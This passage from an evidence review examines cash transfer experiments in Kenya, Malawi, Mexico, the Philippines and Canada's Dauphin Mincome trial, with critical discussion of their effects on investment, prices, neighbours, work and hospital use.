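
Here *c* is consumption and *y* is income, including any payment. *R* is below 1 until the household has paid *I* and above 1 afterwards. Saving therefore loses money until the business opens and earns a very good return after that.

In the main simulation, a household starts with $1,432, and the business costs $2,900. A household that gets a lump sum of about $3,000 can open the business at once. One that gets an extra $131 a month must first save the missing $1,468, which would take more than eleven months even if it saved every payment and its savings kept their value. If the payments last two years, the household would then have only about a year of them left to put into the business, which is too little to justify the months of going without. If they last twelve years, it would have eleven years of payments left. The lump-sum and twelve-year households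 invest, while the two-year household spends its money.

The result depends on how much the business costs. If it costs $1,450, which each household can almost cover from its own wealth, all three invest immediately. All three also invest if it costs $2,900 but the payments are twice as large. A short basic income trial with generous payments might therefore lead to about as much investment as a permanent programme, while one with small payments would understate how much people would invest if the programme were permanent.

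The best evidence for the model is how people saved. In a rotating savings and credit association, members pay in a fixed sum at each meeting and take turns collecting the whole pot, which turns small payments into a large one. Households in twelve-year villages put $192 more a year into these associations, a 70 percent increase. The increase was $44 in lump-sum villages and a statistically insignificant $22 in two-year villages. However, these figures come from a phone survey in late 2022 that asked about the previous three years. For most of that time, the two-year households were no longer receiving payments, so they had less to pay in, regardless of their plans.

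Other evidence for the model is mixed. Households in two-year villages were as likely as the others to make at least one large purchase, though most of these purchases were for the home. The model depends most on the difference in the number of enterprises between twelve-year and two-year villages, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 12 times in 100. The researchers had calculated beforehand that the trial would be too small to compare the paid groups reliably, and they present the model as one possible explanation.

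Another of their explanations applies only when everyone is paid. A woman deciding whether to open a shop in a twelve-year village knows that her neighbours will have money to spend for another decade, while in a two-year village she knows that their payments will soon stop. A trial that promised twelve years of income to scattered individuals would miss this effect. It is present in the Kenyan trial but cannot be separated from the saving motive, because either all or none of the adults in each village were promised twelve years of payments.

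If the early pattern lasts, it weakens the case for a monthly basic income, at least as a way to start businesses. A lump sum equal to two years of payments produced at least as much business growth as the promise of twelve years of payments, which is worth six times as much. But people who receive a lump sum have no further payments to rely on if the business fails, and depression fell less in the lump-sum villages than in the twelve-year ones.

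### Land values and newcomers

In the first survey, paid households valued their farmland 16 to 22 percent higher than unpaid households did. That is $2,300 to $3,100 per household, about as much as GiveDirectly had paid them. The 2022 phone survey found a rise of $5,100 to $5,600, well above the roughly $3,000 that two-year and lump-sum households received in total, although the margins of error include $3,000. Twelve-year households had been receiving money for more than four years by then, so their rise was probably smaller than their payments.

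Households in the lump-sum villages owned no more land than those in unpaid villages, so their gain came entirely from a higher value per acre. Households in the two-year villages reported owning 0.18 acres more, on a base of 1.6. At the average value of land in unpaid villages, this would be worth about $2,800, more than half of the reported rise. But only about 2 percent of households had bought land in the previous year, so such a large increase in acreage is hard to believe.

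Owners did improve their property, but not by nearly enough. Building values rose clearly only in the lump-sum villages, by about $1,900. Besides, the 2022 question was about the value of the land without its buildings, so better houses should not have affected the answers.

The villages may have become better places to live. Lump-sum villages gained about eight households, or 13 percent, and had more shops and services. Twelve-year villages gained about four households, though that could be due to chance. Existing households in all three groups also took in slightly more new arrivals. The newcomers were not eligible for payments, so they probably came for work, customers or relatives. Some of the added households might be old ones that had split up, but splitting tends to make households smaller, and households in the lump-sum villages grew.

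Newcomers can't be the main explanation for the rise in land values, though, because values rose about as much in the two-year villages, which gained no households. Banerjee and colleagues also suggest that people wanted land as a way to store savings, which would raise its price rather than the amount owned. The savings explanation fits the similar rise in all three groups better than migration does.

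It is also possible that people only thought the price of land had risen. There were too few sales to compare their answers with market prices. Someone who has just received several months' income may want more money for a field and report that amount as its value. In the earlier Siaya trial, reported land values were also higher, with no clear rise in rents. The Kenyan evidence is therefore a weak guide to what a young family would have to pay for a plot, although it is good evidence of what owners believe their land is worth.

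### Prices and later surveys

The researchers could not measure prices well. They randomized villages, but people from paid and unpaid villages shop in the same markets, so most markets had some paid customers nearby. They also collected prices in only one follow-up round. Their pooled estimate is that prices rose about 10 percent, with a 95 percent range from a 10 percent fall to a 35 percent rise. In the Siaya grants trial, estimated inflation was 0.1 percent.

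Banerjee and colleagues conclude that they cannot reject stable prices. That is true of their pooled estimate, but in one appendix estimate, prices were 39 percent higher in markets where all the surveyed households nearby were in lump-sum villages than in markets where none were. The range is 1 to 92 percent, and the table contains so many estimates that a few would be statistically significant by chance. Still, even a 10 percent price rise could cancel the measured gain in consumption, and some of the extra business revenue could reflect higher prices instead of more goods. The case for stable prices in these villages depends mostly on the other trial.

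The design is also poorly suited to measuring spillovers between villages. The comparison would understate the gains if unpaid villages sold more to their paid neighbours, and overstate them if unpaid villages lost customers to the new shops. The researchers found no clear sign of either, but they had less than half as many villages as the Siaya trial and did not vary the share paid in each area.

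In *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020), the same team reports on phone surveys during the first year of COVID-19. Recipients had lost the income gains from their new non-farm businesses, although they were still somewhat less hungry and less often ill than people in unpaid villages. The surveys coincided with the lean season before harvest, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss the pandemic caused.

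The 2022 phone survey covered only a few subjects, such as land and savings, so the two-year figures are still the main evidence on businesses and hours worked. When those figures were collected, the twelve-year villages had received no more money than the others. The twelve-year payments are due to run until 2030.

### A lottery across a Malawian district

GiveDirectly's programme in Malawi is far larger. It has a budget of $198 million and is paying up to 230,000 adults in two districts about $700 each, according to Knight (2026) in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*. GiveDirectly had planned to pay $550 but raised the amount to keep up with prices. An article from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives the average as $670. Each adult receives a single sum in two instalments, so this is a universal grant rather than a basic income.

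The main trial is in Chiradzulu, a district of about 460,000 people. Egger, Henning and colleagues (2026), in *The General Equilibrium Effects of Large Universal Cash Transfers in Malawi*, set out the plan for analysing it. Dennis Egger also led the Siaya grants study, and the new design adds another layer of randomization to the one used there:

1. Each of the district's ten traditional authorities, areas under a senior chief, has a saturation of 40, 60 or 80 percent. This is the share of its village clusters that will get any money.
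2. Within those clusters, GiveDirectly pays two-thirds of the villages.
3. Within those villages, it pays every adult.

The Chiradzulu trial covers about 104,000 of the district's 255,000 adults because it needs people who are not paid, although GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025) describes it as cash across an entire district. Even in the areas with the highest saturation, only a little over half of the villages get money, but around individual markets the share of households paid ranges from none to nearly all.

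The payments are worth about 71 percent of a year's consumption in the paid villages and 28 percent of yearly output in the district as a whole. The same calculation gives 4 to 5 percent for the Siaya grants. GiveDirectly's *We know cash transfers improve lives. Can they transform entire economies?* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 85 percent of local GDP, but only for the areas that receive cash.

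The researchers set the saturation of two traditional authorities themselves rather than by lottery, which leaves only eight for a fair comparison at that level. GiveDirectly also insisted on paying the ten villages where the traditional authorities' administrators live, so the researchers will exclude those villages. They plan to rely mainly on comparisons between villages and between clusters, which are much more numerous.

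### What the first Malawian payments did

Egger, Henning and colleagues had not estimated any effects of the Chiradzulu payments when they filed their plan in July 2026. So far there are only a pilot, some early stories and a forecast.

The pilot took place in Khongoni, near the capital, Lilongwe, where GiveDirectly paid $550 to every adult from 2023. GiveDirectly reports that household spending was 89 percent higher a year later and that the share of adults living on more than $3 a day rose from 36 to 79 percent. The 79 percent figure includes the estimated benefit of new roofs, mattresses and other lasting goods, and without it the share is 65 percent. GiveDirectly's earlier analysis had put the starting share at 18 percent instead of 36.

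These results come from GiveDirectly's own surveys, which compared the same place before and after the payments. A good harvest would also raise spending. The payments were so large that they probably caused much of the improvement, but the pilot can't show how much.

The price result is better supported because it compares Khongoni with surrounding areas. GiveDirectly describes the payments as equivalent to doubling the local economy, yet prices rose only about 1 percent more than elsewhere, and the difference disappeared after five months. Traders ordered more stock, new traders arrived, and recipients could shop in Lilongwe. Shopping outside Khongoni helps explain the low inflation, but it also makes inflation harder to measure. If this spending also raised prices in surrounding markets, the comparison would miss part of the increase. A remote district might have more trouble bringing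 in goods.

Knight reports that residents of the village of Kamala, where money arrived in February 2026, have bought the area's first refrigerator, to sell chilled water, and opened a food stall, a rest house and a small cinema. These stories suggest that new kinds of business are opening, but they don't show how many will last. Knight also quotes Egger's estimate of $2.50 in local activity per dollar, which comes from the Kenyan grants, not from Malawi.

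### What payments on this scale can test

In the Kenyan basic income villages, the researchers could compare places that received money but could say little about the markets between them. In Chiradzulu, Egger, Henning and colleagues will measure how much money reached each household's own village and how much reached the land around it, in rings of increasing distance. In simplified form, they estimate

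outcome = *α* + *βA*₀ + *γ*₁*A*₁ + *γ*₂*A*₂ + …

where *A*₀ is the money per adult in the household's own village and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the money per adult in each ring. If every village received the same amount *A*, the total effect would be (*β* + *γ*₁ + *γ*₂ + …) × *A*. This gives an estimate for paying everyone even though most adults in the trial are not paid.

The formula assumes that each extra dollar nearby has the same effect as the last, but a large enough inflow could use up the kind of slack that seems to have kept prices down in Siaya. The Malawian trial is well placed to find such a limit, because almost none of the customers in some of its markets receive payments, while almost all of those in others do. The researchers will also record how busy businesses are during the payments, which they measured only years later in Siaya.

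GiveDirectly pays all the chosen villages in a cluster at the same time, and the researchers randomized the order in which areas around markets receive payments. They can therefore follow prices and sales month by month as the money arrives. They will also track goods entering and leaving the district, which should help show whether local work or imports meet the new demand. The September 2025 election fell between the two phases of payment, so they can also study effects on voting and local public services.

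A second lottery, among businesses in the district's markets, bears on the Kenyan model of lumpy investment. In the south, researchers told about 1,000 traders roughly a month in advance how much their sales were likely to rise. In the north, about 1,650 business owners got the same kind of planning help and a grant of $500 or $1,000. If advance notice is enough to make traders expand, their main problem was not knowing that customers were coming, whereas if only the grants work, it was lack of capital. Higher returns on grants in markets with many customers who received transfers would support the "big push" theory, which holds that investments that can fail one by one can succeed when demand rises everywhere at once.

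These additions total $1.7 million, against about $70 million for households, so they should not distort the main results much. But they could matter for a national programme, because announcing a payment in advance costs very little.

Other economists are predicting the results before they arrive. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers*, a registration for this work, records that several teams visited Malawi in July 2025 and received the data collected before the payments in early 2026. From these data, Kim and VanVuren predict that each dollar transferred will raise local output by $1.10 to $1.50 with little inflation, because businesses have so much idle capacity. This range is well below the Kenyan estimate of $2.50, but within that estimate's margin of error.

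GiveWell recommended $491,700 for data collection (*University of Oxford — Support for GiveDirectly General Equilibrium RCT in Malawi*). GiveDirectly says GiveWell also plans to pay for an independent check of the findings. Surveys for the short-run results continue into 2027. Egger, Mughogho and Walker (2025), who registered the trial, list its end date as December 2035.

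## Other transfer experiments: price rises and effects on people who were not paid

In Siaya, prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average and better-off neighbours gained. Some experiments elsewhere had worse results. Gadenne (2025), in *BREAD-IGC Course on Social Protection*, reports that local prices usually do not change when a programme hands out cash, vouchers or food, but that they do in remote rural areas, with examples from Mexico and the Philippines.

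### Food boxes and cash in Mexican villages

In late 2003 the Mexican government began a food aid programme, the Programa de Apoyo Alimentario (PAL), which grew to about 5,000 very poor villages. It ran part of the rollout as an experiment. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) analysed 194 of the experimental villages. A lottery assigned about half of them to get a monthly box of food for each poor household, a quarter to get cash and a quarter to get nothing. Both food and cash were delivered every two months, two months' worth at a time. About 89 percent of households in the villages that got food or cash qualified, so the programme came close to covering everyone there.

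The cash was 150 pesos a month, about $15, and added 7 percent to a village's total income. The box would have cost 206 pesos in a shop, but recipients would have bought only 116 pesos' worth of it anyway. They ate or resold the other 90 pesos' worth, and Cunha and colleagues assume that they valued this part at a third of its price. That makes the box worth 116 + 30 = 146 pesos to them, almost the same as the cash. The two groups of villages therefore became richer by about the same amount, and the main difference was that trucks brought food into one group.

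Both kinds of transfer let people buy more, which pushes prices up. The box also replaces food that people would have bought from the village shop, which pushes prices down. How far prices move depends partly on how many shops there are. Suppose *N* shops each pay *c* for a unit of food, and customers buy *d* − *p* units at price *p*. A standard model of competition among a few sellers then gives

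*p* = (*d* + *Nc*) / (*N* + 1)

If *d* is 20 and *c* is 10, a single shop charges 15 and four competing shops charge 12. If cash leads customers to want two more units at every price, *d* rises to 22. The single shop then raises its price to 16, or by 6.7 percent, and the four shops raise theirs to 12.40, or by 3.3 percent. A food box that reduces demand at the shops by a net two units lowers prices by the same percentages. With very many shops, the price stays close to *c* even when demand changes.

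The result depends on how demand grows. If extra income multiplied purchases by the same factor at every price, the shops in this model would not change their prices. Whether cash raises prices therefore has to be measured, and the table gives the estimates for the foods in the box.

| Change in price | Food boxes, compared with nothing | Cash, compared with nothing | Food boxes, compared with cash |
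|---|---|---|---|
| All villages | −3.7% | +0.2% | −3.9% |
| Poorer, smaller and more remote half | −4.1% | +1.2% | −5.3% |
| Other half | −3.1% | −0.6% | −2.5% |

The gap between food and cash is statistically clear for all villages together and for the remote half, but not for the other half. The effect of cash is not clear anywhere. In the remote half, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 7. (The paper's text puts this estimate at 1.5 percent. Two columns in its table seem to be in the wrong order, and once they are switched the figure is 1.2.)

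Gadenne lists the experiment as a case of cash raising prices in remote places. The estimates point that way, but the only clear finding is that prices are lower with food boxes than with cash, mostly because the boxes lowered prices. Even the point estimate for cash is modest, given that the payments added about 10 percent to village income in the remote half.

The boxes had the larger effect because they concentrated on a few foods. They brought in about as much corn flour as a village would otherwise have eaten, and more than eight times as much powdered milk. People who got cash spent only 17 percent of it on the foods in the box, half on other food and a third on other things. This spread a little extra demand over many goods, and the data were not good enough to detect small price changes. Surveyors visited at most three shops per village, once, after one to two years of payments. About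 a fifth of the shops were subsidized by the government and had to charge less than the market price, which may also have reduced the effect.

Cunha and colleagues then tested whether remote villages might respond more because their shops had market power, meaning they could charge more than their costs required, or because the villages were isolated from outside markets. They judged market power by whether people paid less per kilo when they bought more, since sellers with little competition can charge different customers different prices. They judged isolation by how loosely village prices followed those in Mexico City. Relative to cash, food boxes lowered prices by 5.5 percent in villages with market power and not at all in the rest. They lowered prices by 6.3 percent in isolated villages and 0.6 percent in well-connected ones. Both factors still seemed to matter when the researchers tested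 them together, though the evidence only just met the usual statistical standards.

These are the best tests so far of why local prices respond to transfers, but they have weaknesses. Cash on its own raised prices by less than 1 percent in both the isolated villages and those with market power, so again the boxes account for most of the gap. Also, according to a note to the table, isolation was measured by how closely price changes in the village matched those in the capital during the programme. If so, a village could look isolated because the boxes had moved its prices.

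The price gap showed no sign of shrinking between 8 and 22 months, which is some evidence of market power. Shopkeepers in 52 of the villages later explained that when demand rises unexpectedly, they fetch stock from a neighbouring town, which is expensive, but if the increase lasts, they order more from their distributors. Their costs should therefore return to normal within months, and with strong competition their prices should too.

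Higher food prices can benefit households that produce food. Three-quarters of households in the study grew crops or kept animals, and farm profits were 186 pesos a year higher in the cash villages than in the unpaid ones, though that difference is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Cunha and colleagues estimated that for a household in the remote half that buys all its food, boxes were worth 28 pesos a month more than cash, or 14 percent of the transfer, but chance alone would produce an estimate that large about half the time.

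### Fresh food and child height in the Philippines

The Philippine evidence is more worrying because it concerns children's growth. Pantawid, the country's main cash programme, pays poor families if they send their children to school and to health check-ups. According to the World Bank, which evaluated the pilot, the programme started in 2009 and later reached 4.4 million households. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used that randomized evaluation to study the effects on families that did not qualify.

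They attribute the harm to higher prices for fresh food. The payments raised the income of an average village by 9 percent, and recipients bought more food. Traders can store rice and bring in more from elsewhere, but fresh food spoils and is expensive to transport, so prices rose only for perishable foods. These were also the foods rich in protein, which young children need to grow. Families outside the programme faced the higher prices without any extra money, and their children ended up shorter for their age.

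Stunting, which means being very short for one's age, rose by 11 percentage points, or 34 percent, among young children in families that were not paid. Those figures imply a rise from about 32 percent of these children to about 43 percent. The effect was still present two and a half years after the programme began. The payments improved nutrition among recipients' children in the same villages.

The pattern of results makes the price explanation more believable. The price of rice did not rise, as it would have if something had raised all living costs. The effects on both prices and stunting were also larger where the payments added more to village income and in remote places. In the 2018 version of the paper, Filmer and colleagues report the biggest price changes in the most saturated areas, where the payments came to about 15 percent of village income.

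The link from higher food prices to shorter children is still an inference. The lottery decided which villages got the programme, but the number of poor households decided how much money each village got. Villages with high saturation were therefore also poorer, and poverty could make children more vulnerable to any given price rise. Nobody randomized the price of fresh food either. An extra 11 percentage points of stunting is a lot to attribute to the prices of a few foods, and anything else the programme changed in those villages could have contributed.

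It is also uncertain how unusual the worst-affected villages were. In the 2018 version, the 15 percent rise in income applies to areas with the highest saturation, but in a revised version Filmer and colleagues give the same figure for villages at the median. If the revised figure is right, the harm extended beyond a few extreme cases. However, according to the published abstract, prices rose in "some markets".

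Part of this harm comes from paying some families and not others. If the other families had been paid too, they could also have spent more on fresh food. But the price would have risen further, and if traders could not supply more, the village could not have bought any more of it. The children's growth would then depend on whether farmers and fishermen could produce more, which the experiment doesn't show.

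### When neighbours gained, and when they lost

Mexico's larger programme, Progresa, had the opposite effect on neighbours. Like Pantawid, it paid poor families who sent their children to school and visited clinics. Researchers compared ineligible families in villages with the programme to similar families in villages without it. Manuela Angelucci and Giacomo De Giorgi found in 2009 that ineligible families consumed more where their neighbours were paid. They attribute this to recipients giving and lending money to others in the village. Another study found that more of the ineligible families' children went to school, though the conditions attached to the money could explain this as much as the money itself. Miguel (2025) reviews this work in *Spillovers and General Equilibrium Effects of Social Protection Programs*.

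Cunha and colleagues report that Angelucci and De Giorgi did not find price rises in Progresa's villages, and point out that these villages were better off than PAL's. This was partly because the government kept Progresa out of villages whose clinics and schools could not cope with more users, and PAL went to places that Progresa had passed over. Researchers comparing the two programmes are therefore also comparing villages that differ in roads, shops and services.

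The neighbours in Siaya gained mostly through wages instead, which made up most of their extra income. Gifts explained almost none of their extra spending. This difference matters for a universal payment, because if shops sell more and hire more, a neighbour can gain whether or not she gets the payment herself. Gifts and loans depend on some people having money when others are short, so there is less such help to give when everyone gets the same payment.

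Miguel, a co-author of the Siaya study, concludes that the wider effects of cash transfers in poorer countries are largely positive. The evidence is still thin. He cites a review that found only 23 studies of the multiplier effects of cash transfers, 13 of which relied on economic models with strong assumptions. GiveWell, which compared the main experiments' results for non-recipients' consumption, was more cautious. It considered the Siaya study the largest and soundest, but was concerned by the size of the negative results in some others.

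Some of the disagreement may come from studying different people. In an earlier Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly chose recipients by lottery from among the eligible households in each village, and the estimated effects on eligible households that lost were negative. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, those households made up only about 10 percent of a typical paid village, while about 80 percent of households had never been eligible. We can infer little from the lottery losers about the households that were never eligible, which were better off and more likely to own a shop. The unpaid households that gained in Siaya were those too well off to qualify.

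GiveWell also warns that most of these studies measure what people spend, not what they consume. If the price of eggs goes up and a family buys the same number, its spending rises but it is no better fed. This problem is minor in Siaya, where prices hardly changed, but serious in places where they did. Measuring child height avoids it, which is one reason to take the Philippine result seriously despite the gaps in the explanation.

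### Average effects on work

Another common fear is that people who get cash will work less. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, combined 115 studies of 72 randomized programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. They excluded programmes with enforced conditions, such as Progresa, but included PAL because officials did not enforce its conditions.

Their method, a Bayesian hierarchical model, assumes that each programme has its own true effect and that these effects vary around a common average. In its simplest form, the model gives programme *j* a weight in the average proportional to

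1 / (*s*ⱼ² + *τ*²)

where *s*ⱼ is the standard error of the programme's estimate and *τ* is how much the true effects vary between programmes. If *τ* is large, a big, precise trial doesn't count for much more than a small one, because it is still only one programme out of many. Crosta and colleagues also divided each estimate by the amount of money paid, so that a grant of $1,000 and a transfer of $15 a month could go into the same average.

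They found that cash made people more likely to work. The estimate for hours was also positive, but too uncertain to rule out no change. Income rose as well. The 2026 version by Crosta and colleagues also finds no evidence that cash discourages people from earning, on average. None of the 72 programmes was in a rich country. One possible reason for the findings is that very poor people need money to look for a job or to buy the tools and stock for a small business. This may be why the results differ from those of the American trial, in which recipients worked one to two hours a week less.

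The average is a good guide to how recipients respond, but a weaker one to what happens when everyone is paid, because it leaves out any wage change that affected both recipients and controls. Crosta and colleagues found similar effects in rural and other areas, and in poorer and less poor countries, which suggests that the direct effect of a payment varies little between these settings. These comparisons don't show whether local shops could supply what recipients wanted to buy.

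### Why prices rose in some places and not in others

The amount of money does not explain why Siaya escaped inflation.

| | Siaya, Kenya | PAL cash villages, Mexico | Pantawid, Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | one grant of about $1,000 | about $15 a month | regular payments, with conditions |
| Size relative to the paid villages' economy | 16% in the peak year | 7% | 9% on average |
| Effect on prices | +0.1% | +0.2%, not distinguishable from zero | fresh, protein-rich foods up, other foods unchanged |

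Siaya had the largest inflow of the three in proportion to its paid villages. Within the Philippines, prices rose more where more money arrived, so the amount seems to matter when other things are similar. Some other difference between the countries must have outweighed the effect of the amount.

Access to markets is the most likely explanation. The main road from the port of Mombasa to Uganda runs through the Siaya study area, which Egger and colleagues think helped to connect it to the wider economy, and the area is more than four times as densely populated as Kenya as a whole. Comparisons within countries also fit, since remote places had larger price effects in the Philippines, a larger gap between the price effects of food and cash transfers in Mexico, and very slightly more inflation in Siaya. However, researchers can't assign remoteness at random, and remote villages tend to be poorer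 and have fewer shops. The researchers who studied Mexico separated isolation from weak competition, but only for the gap between food and cash.

Good roads may spread a price rise instead of preventing it. When shopkeepers in a connected village order more rice, they add a little to demand across the region, and everyone there pays slightly more. Miguel's review cites a finding that hints at this: Mexico's cash payments sped up deforestation nearby, especially where transport was poor. One reading is that villages with bad roads had to clear land to meet the new demand, while other villages bought from farther away, where nobody measured the effects. Cunha and colleagues note that PAL could also have raised prices slightly across Mexico by increasing demand for packaged food, but it reached less than 1 percent of the country's households. A payment to every household would put this pressure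 on prices in every region at once.

In the Philippines, perishable foods became more expensive and other foods did not, which is good evidence that perishability mattered there. This explanation is harder to apply to other countries. In Siaya, price effects were below 1 percent in every category of goods, and in Mexico, cash had no detectable effect on the prices of 51 foods that were not in the box. Perhaps fresh food becomes more expensive only where it is hard to bring in and local farmers have little more to sell. That would fit all three results, but no study has tested it across countries.

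Some of the difference could also come from how researchers measured price changes. The Mexican and Philippine studies compared paid villages with unpaid ones. If the two trade with each other, prices rise in both, and the comparison understates the increase. Remote villages may therefore show larger price effects partly because less of the increase spreads to unpaid villages. This can't explain all of the Siaya result, because the researchers there also tracked money arriving from neighbouring villages.

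Regular payments may raise prices more than a single grant does. Of the possible explanations, this one matters most for a basic income and has been tested least. Crosta and colleagues found that people consume more of a continuing payment and invest more of a lump sum, so monthly payments should put steadier pressure on food prices. In Siaya, much of the grant went into houses and furniture. But the Mexican payments came at regular intervals, so shopkeepers could plan for them, and a planned order costs less than a rushed trip to the next town. The Kenyan basic income villages had both kinds of payment, but the price data were too poor to distinguish their effects.

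## Whole towns and counties: Canada, South Korea and Brazil

The village experiments all took place in low- and middle-income countries, where many people farm or run tiny businesses. In the 1970s Canada tried a guaranteed income in the whole town of Dauphin, Manitoba, which had about 8,900 residents and had ordinary employers, landlords and a welfare office.

The programme was the Manitoba Basic Annual Income Experiment, or Mincome. It covered every family in Dauphin and the surrounding rural municipality, but it did not pay them all the same amount. Calnitsky and Latner (2017), in *Basic Income in a Small Town*, explain that a family of four with no earnings received $19,500 a year (in 2014 Canadian dollars), about 38 percent of the median family income. Each dollar of earnings reduced the payment by 50 cents:

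payment = 19,500 − 0.5 × earnings

A family that earned $6,000 therefore received $16,500 and ended up with $22,500. At earnings of $39,000, the payment reached zero.

Every family had the guarantee, but only about a third had incomes low enough to receive anything, and many of those payments were small. Between 18 and 20 percent of the population took part at some point. A family earning $45,000 got no cheque but knew that one would come if a parent lost a job, so for most of the town Mincome was free insurance. Dauphin therefore provides good evidence of how a community reacts to a universal promise, but weak evidence of what happens to prices when everybody has more to spend.

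The formula gave people another reason to work less. A recipient who earned another $16 lost $8 of the payment, for a net gain of only $8. The American trial and the Kenyan payments had no such penalty, so one would expect people to reduce their work less under them.

Mincome's budget did not keep up with inflation. The project closed in 1979 without an official report, and most of the Dauphin surveys stayed on paper in a government archive for decades.

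### Hospital use

The best-known finding from Dauphin is that hospital use fell by 8.5 percent relative to a matched group, particularly for accidents, injuries and mental health. Forget (2011), in *The Town with No Poverty*, matched each Dauphin resident with three similar people elsewhere in Manitoba, using records from the province's public health insurance, which covered almost every hospital stay. More teenagers also stayed in school until grade 12. Since most families received little or nothing, Forget suggested that the guarantee itself reduced stress.

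*A Reanalysis of ‘The Town with No Poverty’* (Green, 2021) draws the opposite conclusion from the same hospital data. Before Mincome, Dauphin residents used hospitals about 8.5 percent more than the matched group, and by 1979 the gap had closed. But the gap was already shrinking before the payments started, and Dauphin's rate kept falling relative to the matched group for years after they ended. Green's preferred estimate of this trend is about 1.8 percentage points a year, enough to close the gap by around 1979 without the experiment. Hospital use during the Mincome years was about 5 percent higher than the trend would predict.

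The timing also counts against the stress explanation. Two of the largest relative declines came in the first year after Mincome and between 1981 and 1982, when nobody had a guaranteed income. Green suggests that the payments let people take time off work for treatment they had put off, in which case higher hospital use could be a good sign. Birth weight, which doesn't depend on when people choose to go to hospital, did not change significantly.

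Forget's reply (2022), *A Reanalysis of "The Town with No Poverty"*, defends the original result. She argues that Green relies heavily on data from 1974 and 1975, which were distorted by the advance announcement of Mincome, and that he makes doubtful assumptions about how rural hospitals operate. The first objection has some merit, because officials announced the experiment in February 1974 and there are only four earlier years of data. But it doesn't explain why the decline continued after the payments stopped. A change in the number of beds or doctors could also have produced a trend of this size in a town with one fairly new hospital. Dauphin is therefore weak evidence that a guaranteed income would save a health service money.

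### How much of the fall in work came from the neighbours

Mincome also enrolled families scattered across other small Manitoba towns. Some received the same guarantee as families in Dauphin, and others served as a control group. Calnitsky and Latner could therefore measure whether people respond differently when their neighbours have the same offer, which trials with only scattered recipients miss. They counted a household as participating in the labour market in any month it earned wages.

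| Share of households earning wages | Before Mincome | During Mincome | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauphin, guarantee open to all | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 |
| Scattered families with the guarantee | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 |
| Scattered families without it | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 |

The scattered recipients lived among people who could not join Mincome, so their response shows how the guarantee affects an isolated family. Their labour market participation fell by 8.2 percentage points more than the control group's, while in Dauphin it fell by 11.3 points more. Calnitsky and Latner attribute the 3.1-point difference, nearly 30 percent of Dauphin's effect, to the community. Leaving a job may be more acceptable when friends are doing the same, and one young married man said he had joined Mincome because "everybody else was."

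The comparison is clever, but the data provide only weak evidence. Only 45 scattered families had the guarantee, so 3.1 points amounts to one or two families. The estimate is statistically significant only by a very lenient standard, and even that overstates its precision. The published standard errors match those produced by counting every month of every household as a separate observation, but a family's wages in March help predict its wages in April. The true margins of error must be considerably wider, for the 11.3 points as well.

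The Dauphin sample was also older, with 39 percent over 50, compared with 29 percent of the scattered recipients and 13 percent of the control group. More people in Dauphin were therefore likely to retire over three years even without the payments. Mincome selected the scattered families at random, while families in Dauphin decided whether to enrol. Some enrolled because they had already lost work. A 58-year-old woman wrote that her employer was going out of business. Even if the 3.1-point estimate were exact, it would include the effects of anything else that happened only in Dauphin, such as a change in local wages.

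Calnitsky and Latner found the largest falls among young people (18.6 points) and households headed by a single adult (16.2), compared with 7.4 among couples. In a survey halfway through the experiment, about 11 percent of the participants who explained why they had joined gave reasons that implied working less, such as illness, study, small children or a lack of jobs. Single mothers may be an exception. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2024) re-examined the Manitoba experiment and similar American ones and found that single mothers in Manitoba and Denver worked more. Mincome gave single mothers in Manitoba an alternative to traditional welfare, which often cut benefits by a dollar for each dollar earned.

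The 11.3-point fall applies only to households that enrolled. If one household in five enrolled and nobody else's participation changed, participation across the whole town fell by about 2 points.

### Employers' wage offers

Mincome staff wrote to every business in Dauphin and seven comparison towns in November 1974, before the programme was under way, and again in August 1975. The replies went unread until Calnitsky (2016) put them into a dataset in *When Poverty Disappears*.

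| | Dauphin | Comparison towns |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage in advertised jobs | +22% | no change |
| Median hourly wage of new hires | +18% | +12% |
| Businesses that received job applications | 54% → 42% | about 55% both times |
| Businesses that hired nobody in four months | 56% → 73% | 63% → 61% |

One would expect this pattern if workers became harder to find. It goes against the common criticism that employers will cut wages under a guaranteed income because the government is topping them up. One Dauphin employer complained that Mincome was "spoiling people rotten" and that the average business had no chance of hiring help. Wages for hired farm work were also higher in the Kenyan villages with twelve-year payments.

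The direction of the wage effect is more believable than its size. Calnitsky prefers the 22 percent figure because it describes the most recent vacancies, but a fall of about 2 points in the town's labour force would not normally raise wages that much. The 6-point gap for new hires is easier to accept. Only about a fifth of businesses replied, and few of those were hiring. If the 292 Dauphin replies were split evenly between the two surveys, only about 40 businesses had hired anyone in the months before the second one. A single large employer with several vacancies could move a median based on so few. Calnitsky gives no margins of error. Mincome cancelled the survey after the second round, so nobody knows whether the higher wages lasted.

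### Less shame than welfare

In August 1976, 407 adults on Mincome in Dauphin filled in a questionnaire about life in the town. *More Normal than Welfare* (Calnitsky 2016) compared their answers with those of 40 welfare recipients and 98 people in other small towns who received neither Mincome nor welfare.

Ninety-two percent of Mincome participants said they never felt embarrassed around people outside the programme, compared with 65 percent of welfare recipients. Welfare recipients were twice as likely to have tried to hide their payments from friends, workmates or shops. When asked whether they would switch programmes if it raised their income, 70 percent of welfare recipients said yes to Mincome, but only 6 percent of Mincome participants gave an unqualified yes to welfare. One man who had joined Mincome because he needed extra money said he would "suffer" rather than go on welfare.

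Calnitsky attributes this mostly to Mincome's design. Families on Mincome posted a form each month and received a cheque in the mail, while welfare recipients dealt with caseworkers who could investigate them and visit unannounced. Mincome also applied the same rules to low-paid workers and people without jobs, so being on it revealed little about a person.

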